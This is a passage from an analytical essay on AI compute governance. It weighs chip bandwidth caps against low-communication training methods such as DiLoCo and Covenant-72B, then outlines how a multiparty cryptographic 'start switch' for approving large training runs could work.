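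- They used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, which reduced both the computing and the data sent.

Working around the slower links thus took engineering time and computing power, but DeepSeek still trained a very capable model. In a later paper on the hardware, DeepSeek's engineers explain that each server had eight 400-gigabit-per-second network cards, one for each chip, to compensate for the slower NVLink. The export rule allowed this. The cards form the ordinary cluster network in the top row of the table above, which takes a tenth of a second to synchronise a step.

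DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence against bandwidth limits, because its engineers only had to overcome a slowdown of about a factor of two. The rule slowed the links inside each server and left the connections between servers alone. A compute cap would do nearly the reverse, allowing full speed inside the pod and almost none outside it. In the bureau's example, the cap would have slowed the links between pods by a factor of more than ten thousand.

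Such a cap would probably hinder mixture-of-experts models more than others. If a model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, the pods must still exchange gradients for all 671 billion. They therefore exchange about 18 times as much data per unit of computing as they would for a model that uses all its weights for every token.

How little computing DeepSeek needed is more worrying for supporters of a cap. Its 2,048 chips would make only eight pods of 256. At the same efficiency, one pod could have done the main run alone in about fourteen months, without sending any gradients over the slow links. A cap of this size would have delayed DeepSeek-V3 by a year, which may be quite valuable, but would not have prevented it. A cap fixed at a number of chips becomes looser as training methods improve and chips get faster.

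### Scientific computing and serving models

A limit tight enough to stop a large training run will also stop some other work. Weather models and many other simulations divide space into cells and give each chip a block of them. After every time step, neighbouring blocks exchange the values at their edges. A finer grid or a larger region requires more chips, all exchanging data at every step.

By a rough calculation, a simulation that fits in one pod would run normally under a cap, but larger ones would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. A cube of 8,000 cells along each side, with five 8-byte numbers per cell, takes up about 20 terabytes, the memory of a pod of 256 H100s. If the cube is part of a larger simulation, the pod has to send the outermost layer of cells to six neighbouring pods, a total of about 15 gigabytes. That takes 15 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, whereas the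 chips can read their entire memory in a few hundredths of a second.

Serving a finished model to users is less of a problem, because text uses little bandwidth. A pod that generated a million tokens per second would send out only about 4 megabytes per second. Video uses more, but 1 gigabyte per second is enough for about a thousand streams of ordinary quality. Loading a new model into the pod would be slow only if the limit also applied to incoming data.

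The difficulty starts when one copy of a model needs more than one pod. DeepSeek's report describes generating answers with DeepSeek-V3 on a group of 320 chips, already more than the 256 in a pod, because spreading the experts over many chips lets each chip work more efficiently. If a pod boundary split such a group, the activations for every token would have to cross it many times. DeepSeek could use fewer chips per copy, but each answer would cost more.

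How much these side effects matter depends on who gets the chips. The bureau imagined capped chips as an exemption for buyers who would otherwise get none, and wanted to allow AI training "at a small or medium scale". A Chinese weather service is better off with a pod of 256 fast chips than with no chips. But if a government required the same cap on every chip sold at home, its own weather service would lose something it now has. A cap is therefore much easier to justify for exports than as a domestic rule.

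Regulators have had trouble drawing this line before. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly fall under its definition of a supercomputer, and how to restrict only the chips that raise concerns about large-scale AI training.

### Pods that companies already sell

Manufacturers have commercial reasons to make their fast groups larger and have been doing so quickly. Nvidia's servers long held eight chips, but its GB200 NVL72 connects 72. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips, and in September 2025 the company announced a system of 8,192 chips for late 2026. Google's Ironwood AI chips, introduced in 2025, are offered in groups of up to 9,216.

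Chip counts are a crude comparison because the chips and links differ in speed. Still, a limit of 256 chips would leave Nvidia's 72-chip product intact, cut Huawei's CloudMatrix by a third, and divide Google's largest group into 36 pieces. If a regulator set the limit at 9,216 chips, the size of the largest commercial group, it would avoid disrupting any products but achieve very little. At the speed assumed in the worked example, a group that size could complete the 400-billion-weight run alone in about four months.

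Counting chips can be ambiguous because many AI chips now consist of several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia first announced the rack for its Rubin generation as having 144 processors, counting the pieces, and later as having 72, counting the packages. A cap defined by total computing power would avoid this problem and would keep the allowed computing power constant as chips get faster. The formula for the break-even speed is another reason to define the cap this way, since it uses the pod's computing power rather than the number of chips.

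As commercial pods grow, limiting their size also becomes more disruptive. A 256-chip limit would have affected hardly any Nvidia customers in 2023, when the bureau suggested the figure. Once developers and cloud companies have built their software and data centres around groups of thousands of chips, the same limit would force them to break up working systems.

### The missing analysis

Ansari reviewed the literature and found no published quantitative analysis of the right limit, though he may have overlooked one. His finding is consistent with the bureau's proposal, which gives no calculation behind its example. The arithmetic above covers only half of the problem, and only for training that synchronises at every step. The other half is how much data legitimate jobs send between groups of a given size. Cloud companies could work that out from their own records, but they have little reason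 to publish them.

If the traffic of legitimate jobs overlaps with that of training, no single limit will separate the two. A regulator could then try to detect training and slow only that. Ansari reports that software trained on data from a computing centre at MIT identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. That accuracy was measured in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their training.

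## Training methods that need less communication

The estimates so far assume that pods exchange gradients after every training step. The most serious technical objection to a compute cap is that pods don't have to exchange them that often. Since 2023, researchers have developed low-communication training, in which groups of chips work separately for many steps and exchange only the results. If this method works well enough, a developer could combine many capped pods over links that are far too slow for ordinary training.

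### Local training with periodic averaging

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from an older technique for training one model on many separate devices. It repeats the following loop:

1. Every group of chips starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
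3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The differences record how far training has moved each weight, and in which direction.
4. The groups average their differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats the average as one large gradient and uses it to update the shared model. It has momentum, which means that each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.
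6. Every group replaces its copy with the updated model.

Each exchange is as large as in ordinary training, but exchanges happen 500 times less often. The groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so averaging them may produce a worse model than training together throughout would.

In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million weights, which was tiny even in 2023. The model had already gone through 24,000 ordinary steps, and the groups trained it for another 64,000. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary training with the same data and computing. Another ordinary run spread the same computing over eight times as many steps and reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with exchanges every 1,000 steps than with exchanges every 50.

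In the example of 64 pods, each limited to 1 gigabyte per second in total, one 26-minute exchange every 500 steps averages about 3 seconds per step. The run would take 104 days, compared with 50 years without this method and 69 days on an ordinary cluster network, though the resulting model would probably be somewhat worse.

### Exchanging data in the background

In the original DiLoCo, the links between groups are idle for hundreds of training steps, and then the chips are idle while the links carry everything at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) presents a version in which the groups exchange one fragment of the model at a time, keep training while a fragment is in transit, and send each number in four bits. This version needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training and produces models of similar quality.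 The experiments used two groups and models of up to 4 billion weights.

Applied to the 64 pods, these methods give the following times, before any allowance for lower quality:

| How the pods exchange results | Average delay per step | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 26 minutes | 50 years |
| Every 30 steps | 53 seconds | 22 months |
| Every 100 steps | 16 seconds | 8 months |
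| Every 500 steps | 3 seconds | 104 days |
| Every 100 steps, with four-bit numbers, in the background | none | 68 days |

In the last row, sending the whole model takes six to seven minutes, while the chips take almost ten minutes to compute 100 steps. The data arrives in time, so the cap doesn't slow the run.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues also simulated how fast the links would have to be for chips to spend 95% of their time computing. For models of 1 billion to 100 billion weights, their method needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with 100 to 300 for ordinary training. The bureau's limit of 1 gigabyte per second, or 8 gigabits, would be too loose against this method, even though it looked about four times tighter than necessary against ordinary training. The required speed does not necessarily rise with the size of the model, because a larger model takes longer to compute each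 step, which leaves more time to exchange data.

### The cost of separate groups

The main technical reply to the objection is that quality falls as the number of groups rises. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this decline in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, using up to eight groups that exchanged results every 30 steps, and compared them with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. With eight groups, loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest.

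They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. At 10 billion, a run split across two groups did slightly better than ordinary training, and one split across four did 0.3% worse. The trend is a problem for a cap, because the penalty for splitting up a run mostly shrinks as models grow, and the cap is meant to stop the largest ones.

Loss falls so slowly with additional computing that making up a 1% difference takes a lot more of it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from the results that going from one group to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending this to 10,000 groups, Epoch AI estimates that they would need six times as much compute as a single cluster for the same quality.

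By the same rule, 64 pods would need about 2.25 times as much. The 104-day run would then take nearly eight months to match the quality of ordinary training, and the run with background exchange would take about five months. One pod working alone would need 12 years. On these figures, the cap makes the run two to three and a half times as long, which slows training significantly but falls far short of preventing it. According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a slowdown of that size sets a developer back by roughly six to nine months.

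This estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes exchanges every 30 steps, and rarer exchanges reduce quality more, but it comes from small models, which lose more quality than large ones. In the 2023 experiments, a run with 64 groups used eight times as much computing as the run with eight groups, yet perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96, which favours the cap. The gain was probably small partly because each step covered more data, which has diminishing returns in ordinary training too.

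No published experiment has tested 64 groups on a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Charles and colleagues simulated how fast a model with 405 billion weights, about the size in the example, would train, but they did not train it. In the simulation, for chips to spend half their time computing, ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits per second between groups, while training with exchanges every 100 steps needed only 2 gigabits per second. The simulation doesn't show how good such a model would be, which still has to be extrapolated from models about a fortieth of its size.

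### Google's experiments in 2026

Even in Streaming DiLoCo, fast groups must wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this constraint. Each group trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its model to a central program that runs on ordinary CPUs. The program waits briefly, combines the fragments that have arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends the result back. If a group breaks down, the others keep training.

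With eight groups, the method roughly matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8% on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% under ordinary training. Results were also similar for mixture-of-experts models, the type that a cap would otherwise hinder most. Another test combined two generations of Google's AI chips that ran at different speeds, and the resulting model was no worse than one from a run in which the faster chips waited for the slower ones.

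The announcement *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a test that more closely resembles a group of capped pods. Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Conventional synchronisation would have taken more than 20 times as long. The links were slower than the 8 gigabits per second allowed to the bureau's example pod, so a limit at that level would probably not have stopped this run. However, a model with 12 billion weights is small for a company of Google's size, and four groups are few enough that little quality is lost.

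Google has reasons to work on low-communication training that are unrelated to compute caps. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop all the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips and found that ordinary training would do useful work 58% of the time, even if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Their method reached 88%. Companies also want to use spare chips in distant data centres. They will keep improving these methods whether or not any government adopts a cap, so the objection is likely to get stronger with time.

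These methods can still be improved. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes DiLoCo's exchanges as "bandwidth-heavy" and easily disrupted by slow or failing groups. It replaces exact averaging with approximate mixing between groups, much of it done while the chips compute. In experiments with models of up to about a billion weights, training progress ranged from comparable to DiLoCo's to slightly behind it.

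### Covenant-72B and other runs over the internet

The largest public experiments come from small companies that pool chips over the internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which is about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP at 6 FLOP per weight per token. In March 2026 they called it the largest run of its kind.

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could take part. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. In each round they trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in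 2024, even though its participants exchanged results only every 100 steps.

The participants reduced communication by compressing the data they sent with SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). They divided the changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using two bits for each value plus a record of its position. They kept track of what they left out and added most of it to the next round, so that small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. Compression shrank the data by a factor of more than 146, to about 2 gigabytes per participant.

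Because anyone could take part, someone might submit useless or harmful changes. A validator program tested samples of the submissions to see whether each one reduced the model's errors, and selected which to include. A blockchain handled coordination and rewards.

Lidin and colleagues assume 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but at that rate, fetching 2 gigabytes from each of 19 other participants would take about ten minutes, not 70 seconds. They may have meant megabytes. Either way, at the bureau's 1 gigabyte per second, the upload would take 2 seconds and the downloads less than 40. The downloads grow with the number of participants, so this design would be less efficient with hundreds of groups.

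Lidin and colleagues compare their model with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained in ordinary data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. The compute figures use the same rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token.

| Model | Where trained | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
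| Consilience (first run) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is far better than earlier models trained over the internet, and about as good as models of similar size trained in data centres. It does a little worse on some tests. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scores 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. The comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 is a modest achievement.

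Covenant-72B is small by the standards of frontier models. It took about a fortieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute and a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet, which were in the same range, used about a thousandth of the compute behind xAI's Grok 4. A single capped pod of 256 H100s could do all the computing for Covenant-72B in less than two months, without links to other pods. The run is good evidence that low-communication training works for a model of this size, but a cap would not have prevented the run.

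### Who would have enough chips

Internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, much faster than frontier runs, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organisers would have to gather an enormous number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, a protein simulation project and the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could train a 2025 frontier model. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible but unlikely to happen this decade. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, expresses a similar view in the title of its article *Decentralized training isn't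 a policy nightmare — yet*.

This is reassuring about volunteers but has little bearing on a compute cap. A cap is meant to stop a company or government that can afford tens of thousands of chips and controls them itself. Such a developer doesn't need to recruit strangers, check their work or put up with home internet connections. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś and colleagues (2025) distinguish large companies that spread a run over several of their own sites from communities that train a model together over the internet. The large companies matter far more for a compute cap. Kryś and colleagues think new algorithms might allow large-scale training on scattered chips with slower links, and they see opportunities for both groups.

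Large companies still prefer to concentrate their computing power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. But Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, and expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. A company that spreads a run over several sites can lay dedicated fibre between them, so such runs don't prove that training works over slow links.

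The preference for concentrated computing would matter most if only some developers had capped chips. Developers with unrestricted chips could train the same model with perhaps half the computing power, and would probably stay ahead. That handicap may be enough for an export control meant to slow a rival, but not for a rule that no one may train a model above a certain size, because a developer who can supply the extra computing power can still break the rule.

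### Reinforcement learning and inference

A cap is also less effective against reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its initial training. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a math question with a known answer. A program scores the attempts, and a training step makes the better ones more likely. Epoch AI dates the rise of this method to 2024.

Such a run can use most of its chips to generate attempts. These chips don't need fast links to one another, because each copy of the model works independently and its output is text. They need updated weights from the chips that do the training, but they can keep using an old version while a new one arrives. According to Epoch AI, the version in use is often two to five updates behind. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, the largest internet run of this kind up to December 2025, used more than 800 machines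 to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that did the training.

This division of labour suits capped pods. One pod could train while dozens of others generate attempts. Sending a trillion-weight model out of the training pod would take half an hour, which would delay frequent updates, but the other pods could keep working in the meantime. The training still has to fit in one pod or use a low-communication method.

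Inference depends even less on links between pods, if each copy of the model fits inside a single pod. Developers also use inference to produce training data, as Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project did on scattered machines. As developers spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning and inference, a cap will restrict a smaller share of what makes models capable.

The cap still has some effect because reinforcement learning needs a good model to start from. If the initial training takes months longer, everything after it is delayed too. But a developer can skip that stage by downloading a strong model whose weights are public. The value of a cap therefore depends partly on how far public models lag behind the best private ones.

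### Rules that could support a cap

A regulator could respond by tightening the limit. With exchanges every 500 steps, the break-even speed for each pod in the example falls from 4.3 gigabytes per second to about 8.5 megabytes per second. Using four-bit numbers lowers it to about 2 megabytes per second. A limit of 8.5 megabytes per second would still let a pod serve text to a great many users, but the owner would need almost three days to copy a trillion-weight model out of the pod and could send only eight or nine video streams at once. Developers could then compress their data further, as the Covenant-72B run did. The regulator would have to tighten the limit again, but a limit fixed in hardware lasts as long as the chip, while developers can change their software within weeks.

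A registry of chips would let a regulator see that one company owned 64 pods, even if each complied with the cap. The regulator could then ask what the company was using them for, or limit how many it could buy. Low-communication training therefore removes much of the fixed set's main advantage, which is that it needs no registry after the chips are sold.

Limits on memory are another possibility. In the usual form of low-communication training, every group must hold the whole model. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues report that the weights and the optimiser's records take about 12 bytes per weight in their format. A model with 400 billion weights so stored needs about 4.8 terabytes, the memory of 60 H100s, not counting the data being processed. A pod with less memory would have to train a smaller model or use a more compact format. But a pod of 256 H100s has about 20 terabytes, enough for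 more than a trillion weights, so memory would not restrict it much.

Developers might also get around a memory limit by splitting one model across several groups, which would then have to exchange activations at every step. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis Research has compressed activations up to 100-fold and trained a model with 8 billion weights this way. Whether this works for much larger models is an open question. Tight memory limits would make it harder to serve large models, which is a legitimate use.

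Whistleblower programmes, which offer legal protection and rewards to people who report a forbidden run, could work against any training method. A large run needs engineers, months of work and a great deal of money, and better algorithms don't make the people involved less aware of what they are doing. These programmes are probably weakest where the government itself is behind the run.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled how distributed training could be used to evade compute rules. He took the risk seriously and recommended countermeasures that include whistleblowing, chip tracking, and thresholds for both memory and computing power. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also combine several measures. They propose a global system for pausing large training runs, whose eleven mechanisms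 include fixed sets. They compare the system's three parts (hardware limits, chip tracking, and legal rules) to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. They concede that some of the mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use.

Comparing the three measures to a tripod may overstate how much the registry and the legal limit on training depend on the cap on links between chips. Those two would still be useful without the cap, whereas the cap alone would now only make a well-funded developer's training run slower and more expensive.

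## How a shared start switch would work

A compute cap becomes much less effective once developers can train over slow links. A multiparty start switch doesn't have this weakness, because it controls permission to train rather than restricting the network. In principle, it would stop an unapproved run on 64 separate pods as well as one in a single building. But the chips would have to detect that they were all part of the same run, which is probably the hardest part of the design.

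Sastry and colleagues describe the switch in a few sentences and omit most of the protocol, but designs for related mechanisms suggest what the steps would be.

### One approval from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 25,000 H100s for a month, using about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and five parties must approve the run.

The developer would first write a description of the run, listing the training program, the starting weights, the data, the chips, the maximum number of FLOP and an end date. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a similar declaration for checking compliance with treaties. Under that proposal, whoever loads a job onto a cluster would state, in a fixed format, whether it is training or inference, and which parts of memory or which data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.

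Next, the developer ties the description to the files with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is always 32 bytes long with the widely used SHA-256. If one character of the file changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The developer hashes the program, the weights and the data, adds these hashes to the description, and then hashes the description itself. The parties can approve all of this material, even terabytes of it, by signing the final hash.

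A hash shows that a file is the one the parties approved, but not what the file does. If an approved program can fetch further instructions from an unlisted file, approving the program does little to control what the chips run. The chips would have to block such files, or the description would have to include everything the program can read.

Each party then reviews the material and calculates the hash itself rather than accepting the developer's, because the developer could otherwise show it one description and get its signature on another. If the party approves, it signs the hash. A party that refuses doesn't need to send a message, because the chips stay locked until they have enough signatures.

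When the signatures arrive, every chip checks that they are valid, that its identity is on the list, and that the program and data it has loaded match the hashes. The chips must also check one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a developer could mix compliant chips with others that don't follow the protocol, and suggests that each chip require a certificate, signed by the verifying party, from the other chips in its cluster. If all the checks succeed, training begins.

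The permission expires at the date or the number of FLOP in the description, and the developer must ask for more if the run isn't finished. An open-ended permission that the parties could cancel would be weaker, because the owner could block the cancellation, as with an adjustable cap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that refusing to renew a permission is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely.

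Engineers fix bugs and change the mix of data during a training run, and any change to a hashed file would void the approval. The parties could approve ranges for some settings in advance, or require fewer signatures for small changes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests the second approach for updates to the rules stored on chips, with a supermajority required to change the whole system and a smaller majority to change a setting within a given range.

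### Preventing the reuse of an old approval

A signature stays valid as long as the chip trusts the key, so without some protection, a developer could reuse an approval a year later, when the parties might know more about the risks.

The usual protection is a nonce, a one-time random number like those that chips would use to check one another's identities under an adjustable cap. Each chip generates a nonce before the developer asks for approval, and the developer includes all the nonces in the description. A chip accepts only an approval that contains its current nonce, and it deletes the nonce once the run ends, so it will not accept the old approval again. At 32 bytes each, the nonces for 25,000 chips take up less than a megabyte.

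The chip must generate the number, because an operator who could choose it could also repeat it. In one licence design that Ansari reviews, each chip uses small circuits as a source of randomness to generate nonces.

Nonces make crashes and repairs more complicated. Large runs fail and restart from saved copies, so a chip has to treat a restart as part of the approved run, perhaps by checking that the saved copy matches a hash it recorded earlier. A replacement chip has a nonce that isn't on the list, so the developer could include spare chips in the original request, or the parties could allow a limited number of substitutions.

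### Separate signatures or one shared key

Under m-of-n approval, training can start once any m of the n named parties approve. With five parties, unanimity is 5-of-5 and a simple majority is 3-of-5. A chip can enforce either rule in two ways.

The simpler way is to collect separate signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a short program that does this for firmware updates. The device stores the authorised signers' public keys and the required number of signatures. It hashes the firmware and checks the signatures one by one, skipping any from signers who aren't on the list or have already been counted. It accepts the update once it has enough valid signatures. The same program could check a training run if the hash covered the run's description, including the nonces.

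The other way is a threshold signature. The parties each hold a share of a single private key, and a set number of them can produce one signature together. In a toy example, the private key is 7, which is the height of the curve y = 7 + 2x + x² at x = 0. The five parties receive the heights at x = 1 to x = 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three parties can find the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two parties can't, because many such curves pass through their two points, and these curves have different heights at x = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

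In threshold signing, the parties never put the key together, because anyone who did could then sign alone. Each party uses its share to calculate part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature. The parties can also generate the shares jointly, so that nobody has the whole key even at the beginning.

With a threshold signature, the chip only has to store one public key and make one check. The parties can also admit a new member by issuing new shares, without changing any chips. But the signature doesn't normally show who took part, and three former members who kept their old shares could still sign.

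Separate signatures show who approved a run. They also allow rules such as "two governments and one auditor" without much extra work, but the chips need an update whenever the list of signers changes.

Separate signatures are probably the better choice for a start switch. Checking five signatures instead of one takes trivial time compared with a month-long run, and separate signatures provide a valuable record of who approved it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also recommends signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, and threshold versions of those are less mature.

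Neither method makes it easy to prove that a party has *not* signed something. A signature proves an approval, but proving that no signature exists would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. This would be a problem for a government that wanted to assure its rivals that it had approved no secret runs.

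### What counts as one run

If every job needed approval, the parties would have to sign off on weather simulations and student projects. The switch therefore has to let small jobs through, but the work on a single chip doesn't show whether it is a small job or a share of a large one. In the example, each of the 25,000 chips performs 8 × 10^20 FLOP, as much as it would perform in a month of unrelated small jobs.

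The developer's word isn't enough either. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a company that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference when the whole site is working on one training run. It proposes that a secure processor next to each AI chip keep count of the work behind every piece of data:

1. The operator turns the chip off and on again to clear its memory. The secure processor gives the new session a number and sets its count to zero.
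2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of the FLOP performed by every chip that could have influenced the data.
3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

The sum of the counts is then an upper limit on the computing that went into the data on that chip. The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting work twice. If one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would give 5,000 instead of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training.

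With such a count, the chips could run any job until its total approached a threshold, then stop unless they had an approval. The example cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP after about sixteen days. The "start switch" would therefore take effect partway through the run, although a sensible developer would ask for approval before starting.

A developer could still split one run into several by stopping below the threshold, saving the weights, and loading them into a new run, disguised as ordinary data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers two remedies. An auditor could inspect outside data and confirm that people produced it, or the chips could accept only data registered months before. If each run had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and wait three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months.

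It suggests that delaying outside data by a few seconds might be enough for runs that work side by side. That seems too optimistic given low-communication training. In the earlier example of 64 pods that exchange results every 500 steps, almost 50 minutes pass between exchanges, so a delay of a few seconds would hardly matter. Limiting the amount of unexplained data would work better, since each exchange in that example involves hundreds of gigabytes.

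*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking the beginning of a run instead. The developer would create random starting weights from a known number, or seed, and a verifier would repeat the calculation to make sure the weights contained no earlier training. This works only for models trained from scratch. Developers also commonly and legitimately improve existing models, and they would then have to show how much computing had already gone into them.

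The end of a run is just as hard to define, because developers keep training models after the main run. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that calls for hard limits on AI training, proposes counting every computation that could have affected the model. The count includes data preparation, later fine-tuning, and the training of any other model that produced some of the data. A small model that took 10^23 FLOP to train on the output of a 10^26 FLOP model would count as slightly more than 10^26 FLOP.

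That definition would prevent a developer from hiding a large run behind a small one. However, Aguirre stops tracing the history wherever a human has significantly changed the input, and leaves out trial models that people reject. A chip could keep the count, but it can't judge whether either exception applies, so an auditor would have to decide what to include.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes two ways to declare a training run's operations. A static declaration lists every operation in advance, while a dynamic one records operations as the chips perform them. A static declaration would suit a start switch, because the parties could check all of it before signing. But it can't describe mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, in which the data determine where each token goes. For those models, the parties would have to approve the program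 and some limits, then rely on checks during the run. The records for these checks would grow by about a gigabyte per second on a cluster of 100,000 chips, so the chips would have to share the work of analysing them.

### Who signs, and how often

Sastry and colleagues would require all parties to sign, though they also mention handing the decision to a single third party. They name government regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible signatories. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that several authorised people must open together. The comparison supports shared control, but a start switch is harder to design because the lock guards one known object, while the switch must first identify which computing jobs to guard.

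In Aguirre's scheme, a "governor" (by default the company that sells the chips) permits a certain amount of training or inference, and the user must ask again when that amount runs out. The chips could require signed messages from N of M governors, according to a footnote in *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that explains the scheme. One version would require regular permission for any cluster with fast links and a speed of at least 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s.

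Requiring every large cluster to have permission avoids much of the difficulty of recognising a training run, but it also affects large clusters that only serve models or run simulations. Permissions for small amounts of compute would also need frequent renewal. If each covered 10^24 FLOP, the example run would need 20 of them, one every 37 hours. No committee could review a run that often, so most renewals would have to be automatic unless somebody objected.

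Petrie and colleagues describe both approvals for specific runs and operating licences for whole classes of activity. A developer that had passed an audit might get a time-limited licence for very large training runs. A licence could require signatures from every government in a group, from a majority, or from any one of them. Requiring only one signature is a weak safeguard against dangerous runs, because a developer needs to convince only the most lenient government. However, it prevents one government from shutting down everyone else's chips.

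Operating licences require much less of the chip, which may only need a key and a reliable clock. But the signatories then approve a developer rather than a training run, so a developer could pass its audit and start a dangerous run the next day. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that if chips need a new licence every three months, their owner can ignore new rules for that long, while very frequent renewals burden the operator.

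The two approaches can work together. A long licence could cover ordinary use, with separate approval for each run above a threshold. The parties would then see only a few requests a year from each developer.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the switch part of a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member states would first register advanced chips and then audit who holds them. Next, they would require new chips to have security features, which might include location checks, networking limits and multiparty control. Eventually they would withhold chips from countries that stayed outside an international system of AI regulation.

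Belfield's version also requires approval from all parties, but its main purpose is to discourage smuggling. He argues that a diverted chip is useless without this approval. If the switch lets small jobs through, that is true only for large training runs. A smuggler's customers could still run models or train small ones, so an operating licence would be a stronger deterrent.

Some plans for approving training runs don't use the chips to enforce approval, as a start switch would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four included approval by an authority before training, and three included licences enforced through firmware, but only one included both.

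### Five signatories

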